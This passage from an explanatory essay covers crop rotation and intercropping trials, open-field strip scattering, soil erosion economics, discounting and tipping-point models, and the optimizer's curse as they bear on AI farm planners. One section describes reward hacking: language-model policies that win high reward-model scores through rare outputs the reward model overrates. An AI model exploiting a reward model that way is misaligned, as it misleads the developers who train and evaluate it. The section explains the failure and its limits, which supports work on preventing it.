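| Corn, corn, alfalfa, alfalfa | 8.9 t/ha | 6.8% | 10.5% |

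Alternating corn with soybeans, the usual rotation in Ontario, did not reduce the risk of a very low corn yield. Two years of alfalfa instead of soybeans more than halved that risk and raised the mean yield by 8%. The difference in risk was larger on plots with little or no plowing, where the chance of a very low yield was 20.8% for continuous corn and 5.7% after alfalfa. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On plowed land, only the alfalfa rotation's lower risk is clearly distinguishable from random variation.

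The figures are for corn alone, so none of this improvement comes from averaging across crops. Gaudin and colleagues think that clover, alfalfa and small grains improved the soil's structure, so that it held more water and roots could reach that water. The pattern across years at their one site supports this explanation. In hot, dry years, diversifying the corn-soybean rotation and plowing less raised yields by 7% for corn and 22% for soybeans. In cool, wet years, when lack of water wasn't the problem, the benefits were generally no larger than in good years. When it was cold and wet around flowering, soybeans on plowed land yielded 24% less in the diversified rotation than in the simple one.

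A trial at Marsden Farm in Iowa also measured costs. *Increasing Cropping System Diversity Balances Productivity, Profitability and Environmental Health* (Davis, Hill and colleagues, 2012) compared three rotations there from 2003 to 2011. The two-year rotation was corn and soybeans, managed as on nearby farms. The three-year rotation added a small grain with red clover, and the four-year rotation added a small grain and then alfalfa. The researchers spread composted cattle manure on both longer rotations and used much less synthetic fertilizer and herbicide on them.

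| | Two-year | Three-year | Four-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn yield | 12.3 t/ha | 12.7 t/ha | 12.9 t/ha |
| Soybean yield | 3.4 t/ha | 3.8 t/ha | 3.8 t/ha |
| Synthetic nitrogen per year | 80 kg/ha | 16 kg/ha | 11 kg/ha |
| Herbicide per year | 1.9 kg/ha | 0.26 kg/ha | 0.20 kg/ha |
| Fossil energy per year | 8.6 GJ/ha | 4.5 GJ/ha | 4.2 GJ/ha |
| Mean yearly profit, 2006–2011 | $953/ha | $965/ha | $913/ha |
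| Standard deviation of profit, 2006–2011 | $387/ha | $90/ha | $79/ha |

The longer rotations earned about the same mean profit as the two-year rotation of corn and soybeans, with less than a quarter of the variation. The differences in mean profit are too small to distinguish from chance, but the difference in variation is large, even for only six years. The total mass harvested, including straw and hay, varied more in the longer rotations, with a standard deviation of 1.0 tonnes per hectare in the four-year rotation compared with 0.5 in the two-year one. Profit was probably steadier because it came from several products and depended less on fertilizer and fuel prices. An AI system that penalized variation in tonnes would therefore have chosen the two-year rotation, even though one of the longer rotations would have been the better choice for steady profit.

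The longer rotations needed at least about 50% more labor and more skilled management. They also produced much less corn, because corn occupied half the land in the two-year rotation but only a third in the three-year one and a quarter in the four-year one. Corn output per hectare of the whole farm was about 6.2 tonnes in the two-year rotation, 4.2 in the three-year one and 3.2 in the four-year one. Davis and colleagues argue that people eat little of this corn directly and that livestock can eat oats and alfalfa instead. That's a reasonable answer for a farm with cattle, but a manager with a contract to deliver corn would lose nearly half the output by switching from the two-year rotation to the four-year one.

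Intercropping, or growing two crops in the same field at the same time, can also reduce variation with little loss of yield. At trial sites in Mozambique, according to *Sustainable Intensification with Cereal-Legume Intercropping in Eastern and Southern Africa*, fertilized corn grown alone averaged 3.3 tonnes per hectare with a coefficient of variation of 108%. Fertilized corn grown with a legume averaged 3.2 tonnes, not significantly less, with a coefficient of variation of 48%. But without fertilizer, the intercropped corn averaged only 0.8 tonnes and was as variable as fertilized corn grown alone.

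### The price of scattered plots

Rotation changes the soil as well as the mix of crops, so it's hard to tell how much of its effect comes from spreading risk. Scattered plots are a better test. For centuries, farmers in much of Europe worked long, narrow strips spread around the village under the open-field system. On the plains of southern Sweden, a single farm typically had 50 to 100 strips. Walking between them wasted time, and weeds spread from one strip to the next.

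The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argued that farmers accepted this waste as a kind of insurance. Drought hurts dry ridges most and heavy rain hurts wet hollows, so a family with strips in both is unlikely to lose everything. McCloskey (1991) wrote in *The Prudent Peasant* that "Peasants were not perhaps rational in every detail; but they were prudent." *Scattered land, scattered risks?* (Nyström, 2018) reports McCloskey's 1976 estimates that scattering lowered the yearly chance of a disastrous harvest, one less than half the normal size, from 10.8% to 7.5%, and also lowered average output by about 10%.

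A reduction of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of disaster prevents about one disaster every thirty years. Over those thirty years, a loss of 10% a year adds up to three average harvests. This loses far more expected yield than it saves, since even a complete crop failure destroys only one harvest. It could still be sensible for a family that would starve in the disaster year and had no other protection. The even split between crops A and B lowers the expected harvest by 75 tonnes a year and the chance of a shortfall by nine percentage points, so the manager gives up about 830 tonnes for each shortfall avoided, slightly less than one average harvest of crop A. If the two crops' failures had a correlation of 0.5, the manager would get half the protection for the same 75 tonnes and give up nearly two harvests for each shortfall avoided.

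McCloskey estimated the benefit indirectly, from the records of 40 manorial farms on the Winchester estates between 1335 and 1349. This required assuming that strips within one village differ from each other as much as whole farms on different manors do. If strips a short walk apart have more similar weather than farms on different manors do, r is higher than McCloskey assumed and scattering protects less.

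Later researchers mostly found that scattering did protect less. *New Evidence for an Old Controversy* (Cull, Hoffman and Hughson, 1992) used the actual output of individual plots in two eighteenth-century French villages and also found a smaller reduction in risk, as Nyström notes. *Scattering as insurance* (Bekar, 2001) repeated McCloskey's analysis with the full set of Winchester records. McCloskey had assumed that peasants would give up any amount of average yield to make a disaster less likely. Bekar instead let them weigh average yield against variance, and concluded that even very risk-averse peasants would almost never have scattered their land for insurance, because it lowered average yield too much.

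Nyström had the best data, with more than 45,000 harvests from over 1,700 farms in Scania, Sweden's southernmost province. The local vicar was entitled to one thirtieth of each farm's harvest and often collected it in the field, so the church's records track what each farm grew. Land reforms in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries first reduced the number of strips per farm and later gathered each farm's land into one block. Nyström could therefore compare farms with different degrees of scattering in the same years. The table shows the share of farms whose harvest was at least 30% below normal between 1810 and 1841.

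| | Many scattered strips | A few larger strips | One block of land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary years | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Years of general crop failure (1811, 1826 and 1837) | 46.8% | 56.4% | 36.8% |

In ordinary years, scattering worked as McCloskey had predicted, and farms with one block of land were about 50% more likely to suffer a severe failure. But most severe failures on the scattered farms happened in the three years when crops failed across the province, and in those years the farms with one block did better. Nyström suggests that their owners could watch the crop and bring it in quickly when the weather turned, and that they had drained their land and adopted better methods. These explanations are plausible, though three years isn't much evidence. Scattering also shows only a small benefit in a comparison with isolated farms, which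 had always had their land in one place and hadn't gone through the reforms. They had severe failures in 6.2% of years, compared with 5.8% on open fields.

Nyström estimates that a farmer with scattered strips had one fewer severe failure every 167 years than a farmer on enclosed land. Nyström didn't measure average yields, but if scattering also reduced Swedish farmers' output by 10%, they gave up nearly seventeen harvests for each failure they avoided. Few people would give up that much for insurance, so the strips probably had some other purpose. Nyström favors shared grazing, which saved farmers the cost of fencing their own land. Villagers also had other ways to cope with a bad year. *The Prudent Village* (Richardson, 2005) describes fraternities and customary poor laws through which medieval English farmers with a surplus helped neighbors who had run short.

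Besides taking up working time, scattering fields to reduce the risk from bad weather could raise the risk from some pests. *Resource concentration dilutes a key pest in indigenous potato agriculture* examined 140 subsistence farms in the Andes, where the potato weevil is the most important potato pest, and found less infestation where potatoes covered more of the surrounding land. This is the opposite of what people usually expect of monoculture. The paper's statistical model predicts that grouping potato fields together could control the weevil better than chemicals do.

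### Does diversity cause the stability?

The national comparisons can't establish cause. The Minnesota researchers adjusted for irrigation, fertilizer, rainfall and temperature, but countries differ in many other ways, and Mahaut and colleagues describe their approach as correlative. Fertile regions with good roads and many buyers may support more crops and also have steadier harvests, which would make diversity look more useful than it is. Farmers may also diversify because their weather is unreliable, which would hide any benefit. The same problem arises within a country. Schiller, Jänicke and colleagues (2026) related crop diversity on more than 5,500 German farms to the farms' characteristics, soil, terrain and surrounding landscape, and any of these could affect the stability of yields directly.

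The trials in Ontario and Iowa are much stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned rotations to plots at random. But the Iowa trial changed several things at once. The longer rotations received manure as well as extra crops, so the manure may explain some of their advantage. A farm without cattle nearby would have to buy manure or use synthetic fertilizer, and it would need a buyer for its alfalfa.

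Farmers' choices also suggest that diversification has costs the trials don't capture. Davis and colleagues write that mixed farms with livestock and long rotations were common in much of North America until the 1950s and 1960s, when cheap synthetic fertilizer made specialization more profitable. Gaudin and colleagues report that corn and soybeans have increasingly replaced small grains in Ontario over the past thirty years. If longer rotations earn as much with less risk, it's strange that so few farmers use them. Some farmers may be overlooking a good opportunity, but the Iowa profit figures leave out management time and federal subsidies, and they come from a trial too small to affect prices. If every farm in Iowa began selling oats and alfalfa, the prices of both would fall sharply, and the longer rotations would earn less.

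## Why can a yield-maximizing plan wear out the soil?

The alfalfa in the Ontario trial helped the corn that followed it, probably by leaving soil that held more water. Soil is a stock, meaning it carries over from one period to the next and renews slowly, as do fish populations and groundwater. A plan that maximizes yield can run down a stock for two reasons. First, the objective may leave out the stock, so damaging it doesn't lower the plan's score. Adding the stock to the model fixes this. Second, even an objective that includes the stock and every harvest that depends on it may give later harvests so little weight that using up the soil now scores higher.

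### An objective with no soil in it

A system that maximizes one season's yield or profit gives no weight to the soil's condition in later seasons. Corn stover, the stalks and leaves left in the field after harvest, can be used to make biofuel, but it also shelters the ground from rain. *Soil erosion and lateral carbon fluxes from corn stover-derived biofuel* simulates stover removal in the US Midwest and finds that taking 66% of it from land under continuous corn triples erosion, from 2.2 to 6.6 tonnes per hectare a year. Conservation practices roughly halve both figures, but removal still triples erosion. A system that counts the revenue from stover but not the damage to the soil would sell as much stover as the machinery could collect.

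### The price of a lost millimeter

McConnell (1983), in *An Economic Model of Soil Conservation*, modeled a farmer who does take account of the soil. Coxhead (1995) sets out the model in *Economic Modeling of Land Degradation in Developing Countries*. The farmer picks a rate of soil loss s and an amount of bought inputs z, such as fertilizer, to maximize

∫ e^(−rt) × [p × h(t) × G(s, x, z) − c × z] dt

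while the soil depth x changes each year by k − s, where k is the rate at which new soil forms. G is the harvest, p its price, h(t) the effect of better technology over time and c the cost of the inputs. The discount rate r makes money count for less the later it comes. Farming harder raises s, and G with it, but leaves a smaller x for every later harvest. The farmer should therefore accept another millimeter of loss whenever it brings in more this year than the discounted value of all the later grain it costs.

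Iowa State University Extension's *Soil Erosion Crop Productivity and Cultural Practices* reports that each inch of lost topsoil reduces productivity by 5.65%, or 0.22% per millimeter, which allows a rough estimate of the value of that later grain. Losing a millimeter today reduces every future annual harvest by 0.22%. At a discount rate of 3%, these losses are worth 0.22 ÷ 0.03, or about 7% of one harvest, and at 1% they are worth 22%. If a conservation practice saves a millimeter of topsoil a year but reduces the harvest by 10%, a farmer with a discount rate of 1% should adopt it and a farmer with a rate of 3% should not. The second farmer would be following the objective correctly, but after about 45 years the unprotected land would yield less than the protected land, even with the 10% reduction.

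The graph's line may be too steep for a modern farm. Iowa State University Extension's *Soil erosion and crop productivity* takes the graph from a 1964 article, and US farmers now use far more fertilizer. Coxhead explains that in McConnell's model, the best rate of soil loss is more likely to exceed k if fertilizer can substitute for soil depth, or if better technology keeps revenue rising while the soil thins.

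McConnell argued that under most institutional arrangements farmers and society would choose the same rate of erosion, so governments should act only where erosion causes significant pollution. This argument depends on land and credit markets working well. If buyers pay less for thin soil, even an owner who plans to sell in ten years has a reason to protect it. A tenant on a short lease lacks that reason, and a farmer who can borrow only at high rates will discount the future at more than the market rate. *Soil Erosion and Land Prices* (Fletcher, 1985) described a "significant controversy" over whether land prices adequately reflect long-term erosion damage. An AI system with a one-season objective gives no weight to later losses from erosion unless its builder includes the value of the soil left at the end of the season.

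### Stocks that grow more slowly than money

Even a sole owner with no rival hunters may make the most profit by destroying a stock completely. Imagine a whale population worth $100 million that can grow by at most 3% a year. Harvesting only the growth brings in at most $3 million a year, while killing all the whales and investing the money at 6% brings in $6 million a year. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, found that extinction maximizes the present value of profit if the discount rate is far enough above the stock's fastest possible growth rate and the last animals are still worth catching.

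The result does not hold in every case. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser let the benefit of the harvest vary nonlinearly with its size. In their model, if the interest rate exceeds the stock's growth potential, extinction is optimal only when the starting stock is already small.

Soil renews far more slowly than whales do. The US Department of Agriculture treats losses of up to 1 mm a year as tolerable. UMass Amherst's *Saving Our Soil* puts that limit at an average of 25 times the sustainable rate, which implies a sustainable rate of about 0.04 mm a year. At that rate, a layer 30 cm deep would grow by about 0.013% a year, well below any ordinary interest rate. But a farmer can't sell the topsoil all at once, as the owner of the whales can sell them, and soil earns money by staying in the field. How fast a profit-maximizing farmer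 uses it up therefore depends mostly on how much each millimeter adds to later harvests.

That amount can jump if the soil is thin enough to run out. Coxhead describes a study of vegetable growers in the Philippine uplands, where the rooting zone may be only a few centimeters deep. Building terraces looked several times more worthwhile once the model included a limit on how many years the land could last. Coxhead also describes a 1989 model by Perrings in which herders have no credit or insurance and must meet a minimum level of subsistence. When the pasture gets worse, they keep more animals, which wears it out faster. A manager who must have 350 tonnes every year could likewise wear out failing land faster, so setting a minimum for this year's harvest doesn't by itself protect the soil.

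### A farm that can collapse

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) presents a very small model with a threshold. The land is either prosperous or degraded, and each year the farmer puts high or low pressure on it. On prosperous land, low pressure earns a reward r_l and carries no risk. High pressure earns a larger reward r_h, but with probability δ the land collapses that year and earns nothing. Degraded land earns nothing. It recovers with probability ρ each year under low pressure and never recovers under high pressure.

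The careful policy applies low pressure every year. The risky policy applies high pressure while the land is prosperous and low pressure while it is degraded. Barfuss and colleagues use a discount factor γ, the weight from 0 to 1 that the objective gives to next year's reward relative to this year's. A policy's value is the weighted average of its yearly rewards, where each year's weight is γ times the previous year's. The careful policy earns r_l every year if the land starts out prosperous, so its value is r_l for any γ.

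The risky policy has one value on prosperous land, V_p, and another on degraded land, V_d:

V_p = δ × γV_d + (1 − δ) × [(1 − γ)r_h + γV_p]

V_d = (1 − ρ) × γV_d + ρ × γV_p

Solving the two equations together gives

V_p = r_h × (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) ÷ (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

For farming, Barfuss and colleagues assume that intensively farmed land lasts about 100 years before it collapses, a figure from the wheatbelt of Western Australia, and takes about 300 years to recover. A state that lasts N years on average has a probability of 1 ÷ (N + 1) of ending in any one year, so δ is 1/101 and ρ is 1/301. If careful farming earns half the high reward, the comparison is:

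| Discount factor γ | Weight on a reward 100 years ahead | Value of risky policy | Value of careful policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.99 r_h | 0.50 r_h |
| 0.97 | 5% | 0.77 r_h | 0.50 r_h |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.57 r_h | 0.50 r_h |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 r_h | 0.50 r_h |

In every row, the risky policy leaves the land degraded about three quarters of the time, δ ÷ (δ + ρ). The rows differ only in the weight given to the degraded years, and the top row is equivalent to a one-season objective. The careful policy becomes better at a discount factor of about 0.993, or a discount rate of roughly 0.7% a year. A system that maximizes the long-run average without discounting chooses careful farming, so averaging over good and bad outcomes doesn't ruin the land in this model.

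The discount factor applies to each decision, so the same value can discount a distant reward very differently depending on how often a system acts. In a reinforcement-learning controller that acts once a day, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward one year away less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one.

Barfuss and colleagues then compare three standards for a policy. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. It is sustainable if every state that the land eventually visits has at least a chosen minimum value. It is safe if the land ends up staying within the safe operating space, the set of states in which a system is unlikely to cross a threshold into a worse lasting state. Here that set contains only prosperous land. They found that a policy can meet any combination of the three standards, including none. With the farming timescales, and careful farming again earning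 half the high reward, four cases are enough to produce all eight combinations:

| Discount factor | Minimum acceptable value | Risky policy is | Careful policy is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.1 r_h | optimal and sustainable | sustainable and safe |
| 0.99 | 0.6 r_h | optimal only | safe only |
| 1 | 0.1 r_h | sustainable only | all three |
| 1 | 0.6 r_h | none of the three | optimal and safe |

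The definition of "sustainable" used here is lenient toward the risky policy. Degraded land earns nothing for 300 years on average, but it passes the test if the chance of eventual recovery gives it enough value. When Barfuss and colleagues let all the parameters range evenly between 0 and 1, the three standards agreed about 45% of the time. In the most common disagreement, the risky policy was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

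The paper describes its application to real systems as qualitative and illustrative, and the farming result depends heavily on rough inputs. Estimates of soil recovery time in its sources range from 20 to 1,000 years. At 20 years, the risky policy would average 0.82 of the high reward even without discounting and would be the better choice. The result also depends on the assumption that degraded land produces nothing. If it still produced 83% of a full harvest, the risky policy would average about 0.87 of the high reward.

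### What the Corn Belt has lost

That 83% is close to what the best regional evidence implies for the US Corn Belt. In *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt*, Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2021) looked for farmland that had lost its entire A-horizon, the upper layer rich in organic carbon. Soil without this layer looks lighter from above, so they used satellite images to find it. They then related its location to the curvature of the land and used elevation data to extend the estimate to 390,000 square kilometers.

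"The Extent of Soil Loss across the US Corn Belt" estimates that 35% (±11 percentage points) of the cultivated area has lost its A-horizon, or topsoil, and that the loss lowers crop yields by 6% (±2 points). This costs farmers about $2.8 billion a year. If the 6% is an average over all the cropland, the eroded third yields about 17% less than it would with its topsoil intact. Rounded hilltops have lost the most, which suggests that plowing is an important cause, because it drags soil downhill. The models used for national estimates of US soil loss leave out erosion from plowing.

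Smithsonian magazine's *The Nation's Corn Belt Has Lost a Third of Its Topsoil* reports that government soil surveys had found no complete loss of topsoil in the same fields. One agronomist told the magazine that the 35% estimate may be a little high and that researchers should check it on the ground, while another had no objection to it. The map also doesn't show whether soil was lost in the 1930s or last year, so it's weak evidence about present methods.

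UMass Amherst estimates that the Midwest has lost 57.6 billion tonnes of soil over about 160 years. Later work by the same research group forecasts that the region will lose another 8.8 billion tonnes over the next century if practices don't change. That is about a quarter of the historical average per year, partly because erosion slows as less soil remains.

### Forty-five years of fertilizer

Soil can also lose quality without washing away, and a short trial may miss this. *Effects of Long-Term Fertilization Regimes on Crop Yield Stability and Grain Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on plots in Tianjin, northern China, where researchers have grown wheat and maize in rotation since 1979. Some plots received only nitrogen, some received nitrogen with phosphorus and potassium, and some received nitrogen with a high rate of manure.

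For the first twenty years, the plots with all three mineral nutrients yielded slightly more than the plots with nitrogen and manure, though the difference wasn't significant. From 1999 to 2015 the manured plots yielded more, and after 2015 the gap widened. The plots with only nitrogen did badly from the start, and from 1999 to 2015 they yielded no more than plots with no fertilizer at all. Over the whole trial, nitrogen with manure produced 82% more maize and 163% more wheat than nitrogen alone. Yields were also steadier with manure, with a coefficient of variation of 12% rather than 30% for maize and 24% rather than 36% for wheat.

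The comparison with nitrogen alone exaggerates the value of manure, because those plots lacked phosphorus and potassium, which manure supplies. The mineral mixture is a fairer comparison, and it also gave maize a coefficient of variation of 12%. The researchers also switched from farmyard manure to chicken manure and then to commercial organic fertilizer, at about the times when the manured plots pulled ahead. Either better soil or richer manure may explain the growing lead. In either case, an optimizer fitted to the first twenty years of data would not have spent money on manure.

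In the 27-year maize trial in *Relative contribution of maize and external manure amendment to soil carbon sequestration*, mineral fertilizer kept the soil's organic carbon steady, while manure and mineral fertilizer together raised it the most. Soil pH fell by 1 to 1.4 units on every plot without manure, so acidity rose at least tenfold. Even the unfertilized plots acidified, so fertilizer can't be the whole cause, but doubling the mineral dose lowered pH by a further 0.3. *Effects of Long-Term Application of Nitrogen Fertilizer on Soil Acidification* explains how nitrogen contributes. Soil microbes release acid when they turn ammonium into nitrate, and plants neutralize some of it when they take up the nitrate. If farmers apply more nitrogen than the crop can use, the surplus nitrate washes out and the acid stays in the soil.

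### Can farmers replace what the soil provided?

So far, farmers have replaced much of it. US maize yields rose by about 3% a year over Duvick's fifty years, so two average years of improvement would offset a 6% loss from erosion. The USDA Economic Research Service cites a 1989 estimate that erosion would lower productivity by only 3.5% over a hundred years. McConnell's model makes some depletion worthwhile under these conditions, because technology improves faster than the soil declines.

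But the 6% loss recurs every year, and it amounts to more tonnes as yields rise. Steadily rising yields also make the loss hard to see. US maize farmers also spend about half a billion dollars a year on extra fertilizer to make up for degraded soil, according to a modeling study summarized in the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Soil degradation costs farmers a half billion dollars every year*.

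Fertilizer replaces nutrients much better than it replaces the soil's capacity to hold water. Eroded land may therefore yield about as much as intact land in ordinary years but less in dry ones, though the Corn Belt estimate can't confirm this because it is an average. A farmer can restore nutrients within a few seasons and treat acid soil with lime, but a lost centimeter of topsoil takes about 250 years to form at 0.04 mm a year.

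No-till farming, which means planting without plowing, prevents the loss. Farmers already use it on about 40% of Midwestern cropland, and in the UMass Amherst model, using it everywhere would prevent about 95% of the erosion forecast for the next century. But in the Ontario trial, very low yields of continuous corn were more likely with little or no plowing, though this wasn't so for corn after alfalfa. An Iowa farmer told Smithsonian magazine that no-till "never quite worked until I added cover crops," which hold the soil in place between cash crops.

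The relative reward for careful farming matters more than any other number in the Barfuss model. Barfuss and colleagues assumed that careful farming earns between 30% and 70% of the high reward. In the Iowa trial, the four-year rotation earned 96% as much as corn and soybeans. If a rotation like that is enough to prevent a collapse, which the trial didn't test, careful farming is the better choice at any discount factor above about 0.77. That corresponds to a discount rate of nearly 30% a year, so even a planner that discounted future rewards very heavily would protect the soil, provided that its model included the soil.

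## Why does strong optimization make systems fragile?

A planner can include the soil in its model and still choose a fragile plan. Optimizing harder means comparing more plans and demanding a higher score, and this can go wrong in four ways. The planner may pick plans whose value it has overestimated, shift losses onto things that nobody measures, use up slack that matters only in unexpected conditions, or suppress small fluctuations in a way that causes larger ones later.

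### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a seed company tests ten wheat varieties that all have a true average yield of 10 tonnes per hectare. Each trial has a standard error of 1 tonne, so luck typically moves a result up or down by about that much. Each trial is unbiased, but the highest of the ten results will average about 11.5 tonnes. A manager who needs 350 tonnes and expects the top variety to yield 11.5 tonnes per hectare will plant about 30 hectares instead of the 35 needed, and will harvest only about 300 tonnes in an average year.

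Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose we choose the option with the highest estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so it falls short of its estimate by at least as much as the best option does. The best option's shortfall averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the chosen option's shortfall must average at least zero.

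The curse grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the overestimate averages 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options and about 2 with thirty. It shrinks if the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives these figures for three options:

| Gap between true values (standard errors) | Average overestimate (standard errors) | Chance of picking the best option |
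| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the top row, picking the "wrong" option costs nothing because all three are equally good. The harm comes from relying on the estimate.

Choices get worse when some options have been tested less than others, because noisy results are more likely to be extreme. In *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024) calculated the size of this effect for plant breeding. In their example, a breeder has two groups of candidates of equal size and equal average quality. Trial results have a correlation of 0.6 with true genetic value in one group and 0.9 in the other. If the breeder keeps the top 10% by raw results, 72% of them come from the poorly tested group, when the best share would be 28%. If the breeder keeps only the top 1%,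 95% come from that group, when the best share would be 5%. Choosing the right mix would increase the breeder's gain by 14.5% in the first case and 42% in the second, so the mistake matters more when selection is stricter.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which combines each result with what the breeder knew before the trial. In the simplest case, this pulls every result toward the average:

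corrected estimate = average + w × (result − average)

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here w equals the square of the correlation, so it is 0.36 for the poorly tested group and 0.81 for the well-tested one. If the average yield is 10 tonnes, a result of 12.7 for a poorly tested variety shrinks to 11.0, while a result of 11.5 for a well-tested one shrinks only to 11.2, so the well-tested variety has the higher corrected estimate. For the ten identical wheat varieties, the true values don't vary, so w is 0 and the winner's corrected estimate is 10.

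Shrinkage works only as well as the breeder's estimate of how much the varieties truly differ. If that estimate is too high, w is too large and part of the curse remains. Melchinger and colleagues note that the small families used in plant breeding make this difference hard to estimate. They also warn that estimates for varieties with many well-tested relatives shrink less, so strict selection tends to favor close relatives descended from a few top ancestors. A correction that raises the average can therefore narrow the genetic base, which is dangerous if the selected varieties share a weakness, as US corn did in 1970.

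Another remedy is to test the winner again and believe only the second result. This works if the first error was luck, but not if both tests rely on a model that makes the same mistake twice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could improve on random placement. The standard method fits a model to past data, uses it to find the best assignment and then uses a model to predict the result. It predicted employment gains of around 60%, all of them spurious. The paper also shows that large spurious gains can appear even if the model is accurate on past data and researchers choose the policy with one dataset and evaluate it with another. The optimizer selects pairings of people and cities that were rare in the past, and the model's errors are largest for those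 pairings.

An AI system that picks a variety and a fertilizer rate for every field has the same problem, because most combinations have never been tried on that field. A safer check is to assign some treatments at random and then look only at the fields where the random choice matched the system's recommendation. This requires no model of what would have happened under other treatments, but it leaves few fields to compare if there are many possible treatments. Bastani and colleagues report that after they shared their criticism, the researchers behind one refugee-matching system used a similar model-free method to establish real gains. The curse had made the earlier evidence unreliable, but that didn't make the system useless.

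Reinforcement learning can build the optimizer's curse into training. Q-learning, a common method, estimates how much future reward each action will bring and updates that estimate using the highest estimate among the next available actions. The highest estimate is usually too high, so the update carries the error into the estimates for earlier actions. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it.

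### Improving what is measured

A precise estimate can also leave out something important. Yield, for example, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. The more of a limited resource a system devotes to the proxy, the less remains for everything else.

Suppose a farm has ten hours of labor a week to divide between the crop and the soil, and the benefit to each is the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split is best, with a total benefit of 4.5. If the objective includes only the crop, the optimizer gives it all ten hours and the total falls to 3.2. Starting from an even split, the first hour moved from the soil to the crop is nearly an even trade, raising the crop's benefit by 0.21 and lowering the soil's by 0.24. The last hour moved raises the crop's benefit by 0.16 and lowers the soil's by 1. Most of the loss therefore comes from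 the final stage of optimization, which is one argument for methods such as quantilizers that limit how strongly a system optimizes.

Proxies can fail even without such a trade-off. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyzed this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is error, and ask what happens to V if a system accepts only options with very high U.

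When the error X is independent of the true value V, the effect of raising the score cutoff depends on the tails of their distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the cutoff eventually leaves V no better on average than it would be for an option picked at random, because nearly all the highest scores come from enormous errors. If X has a very light tail and V has no upper limit, raising the cutoff keeps improving V.

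The difference can be large even if the errors have the same standard deviation. Let V follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let X have a standard deviation of 1.73. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy score (average = 0) | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
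| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, doubling the score halves the true benefit.

Developers often train language models to earn a high score from a "reward model", which predicts human ratings, and add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behavior. Kwa and colleagues' main result is a proof that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and no more true value than the original model. Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output that the reward model enormously overrates.

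Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the heavy-tailed failure isn't what usually happens today. But earlier research had found that true performance declines when a system optimizes small reward models too hard. They think this is because error and true value aren't independent, so the guarantee for light tails doesn't apply. Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure but causes a new problem if the real stakes are also heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

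Crop yields have a physical ceiling, so a yield sensor is unlikely to produce errors of unlimited size. The trade-off between yield and unmeasured things such as soil is probably the greater danger on a farm, since it doesn't require unusual errors. The builders of the hotel cooling controller avoided a similar trade-off by not rewarding extra energy savings.

### A forest tuned to the expected sparks

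Slack, such as unplanted land or spare stock, looks like waste in a model of ordinary conditions. Carlson and Doyle used a simple forest model to show that when an optimizer keeps slack only where it predicts trouble, the system becomes fragile to trouble it didn't predict. They called this "highly optimized tolerance", also the title of their paper.

The model forest is a 32-by-32 grid where each square holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterward. Sparks are most likely in one corner. An algorithm plants trees one at a time, always choosing the square that raises the expected yield the most.

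The algorithm reaches yields above 0.9. It leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks, which divide the forest into small patches where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare. A forest planted at random yields far less, because above a certain density most of its trees form one huge cluster that a single spark can burn. Optimization makes the forest much more robust to the pattern of sparks it was designed for. But if sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A single extra tree in a firebreak can also let a fire spread to the next patch.

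As a smaller example of the trade-off, suppose 99% of sparks land in one half of a forest, and there are enough firebreaks to make eleven patches.

| Layout | Average loss with expected sparks | Largest possible fire | Average loss if sparks land evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 patches in the busy half, 1 in the quiet half | 5.45% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 9 in the busy half, 2 in the quiet half | 5.75% | 25% | 15.3% |
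| 11 equal patches across the forest | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The first layout has the highest expected yield, but it loses three times as much as a layout of equal patches if the sparks change. The second layout's expected yield is only 0.3 percentage points lower, and its largest possible fire is half the size.

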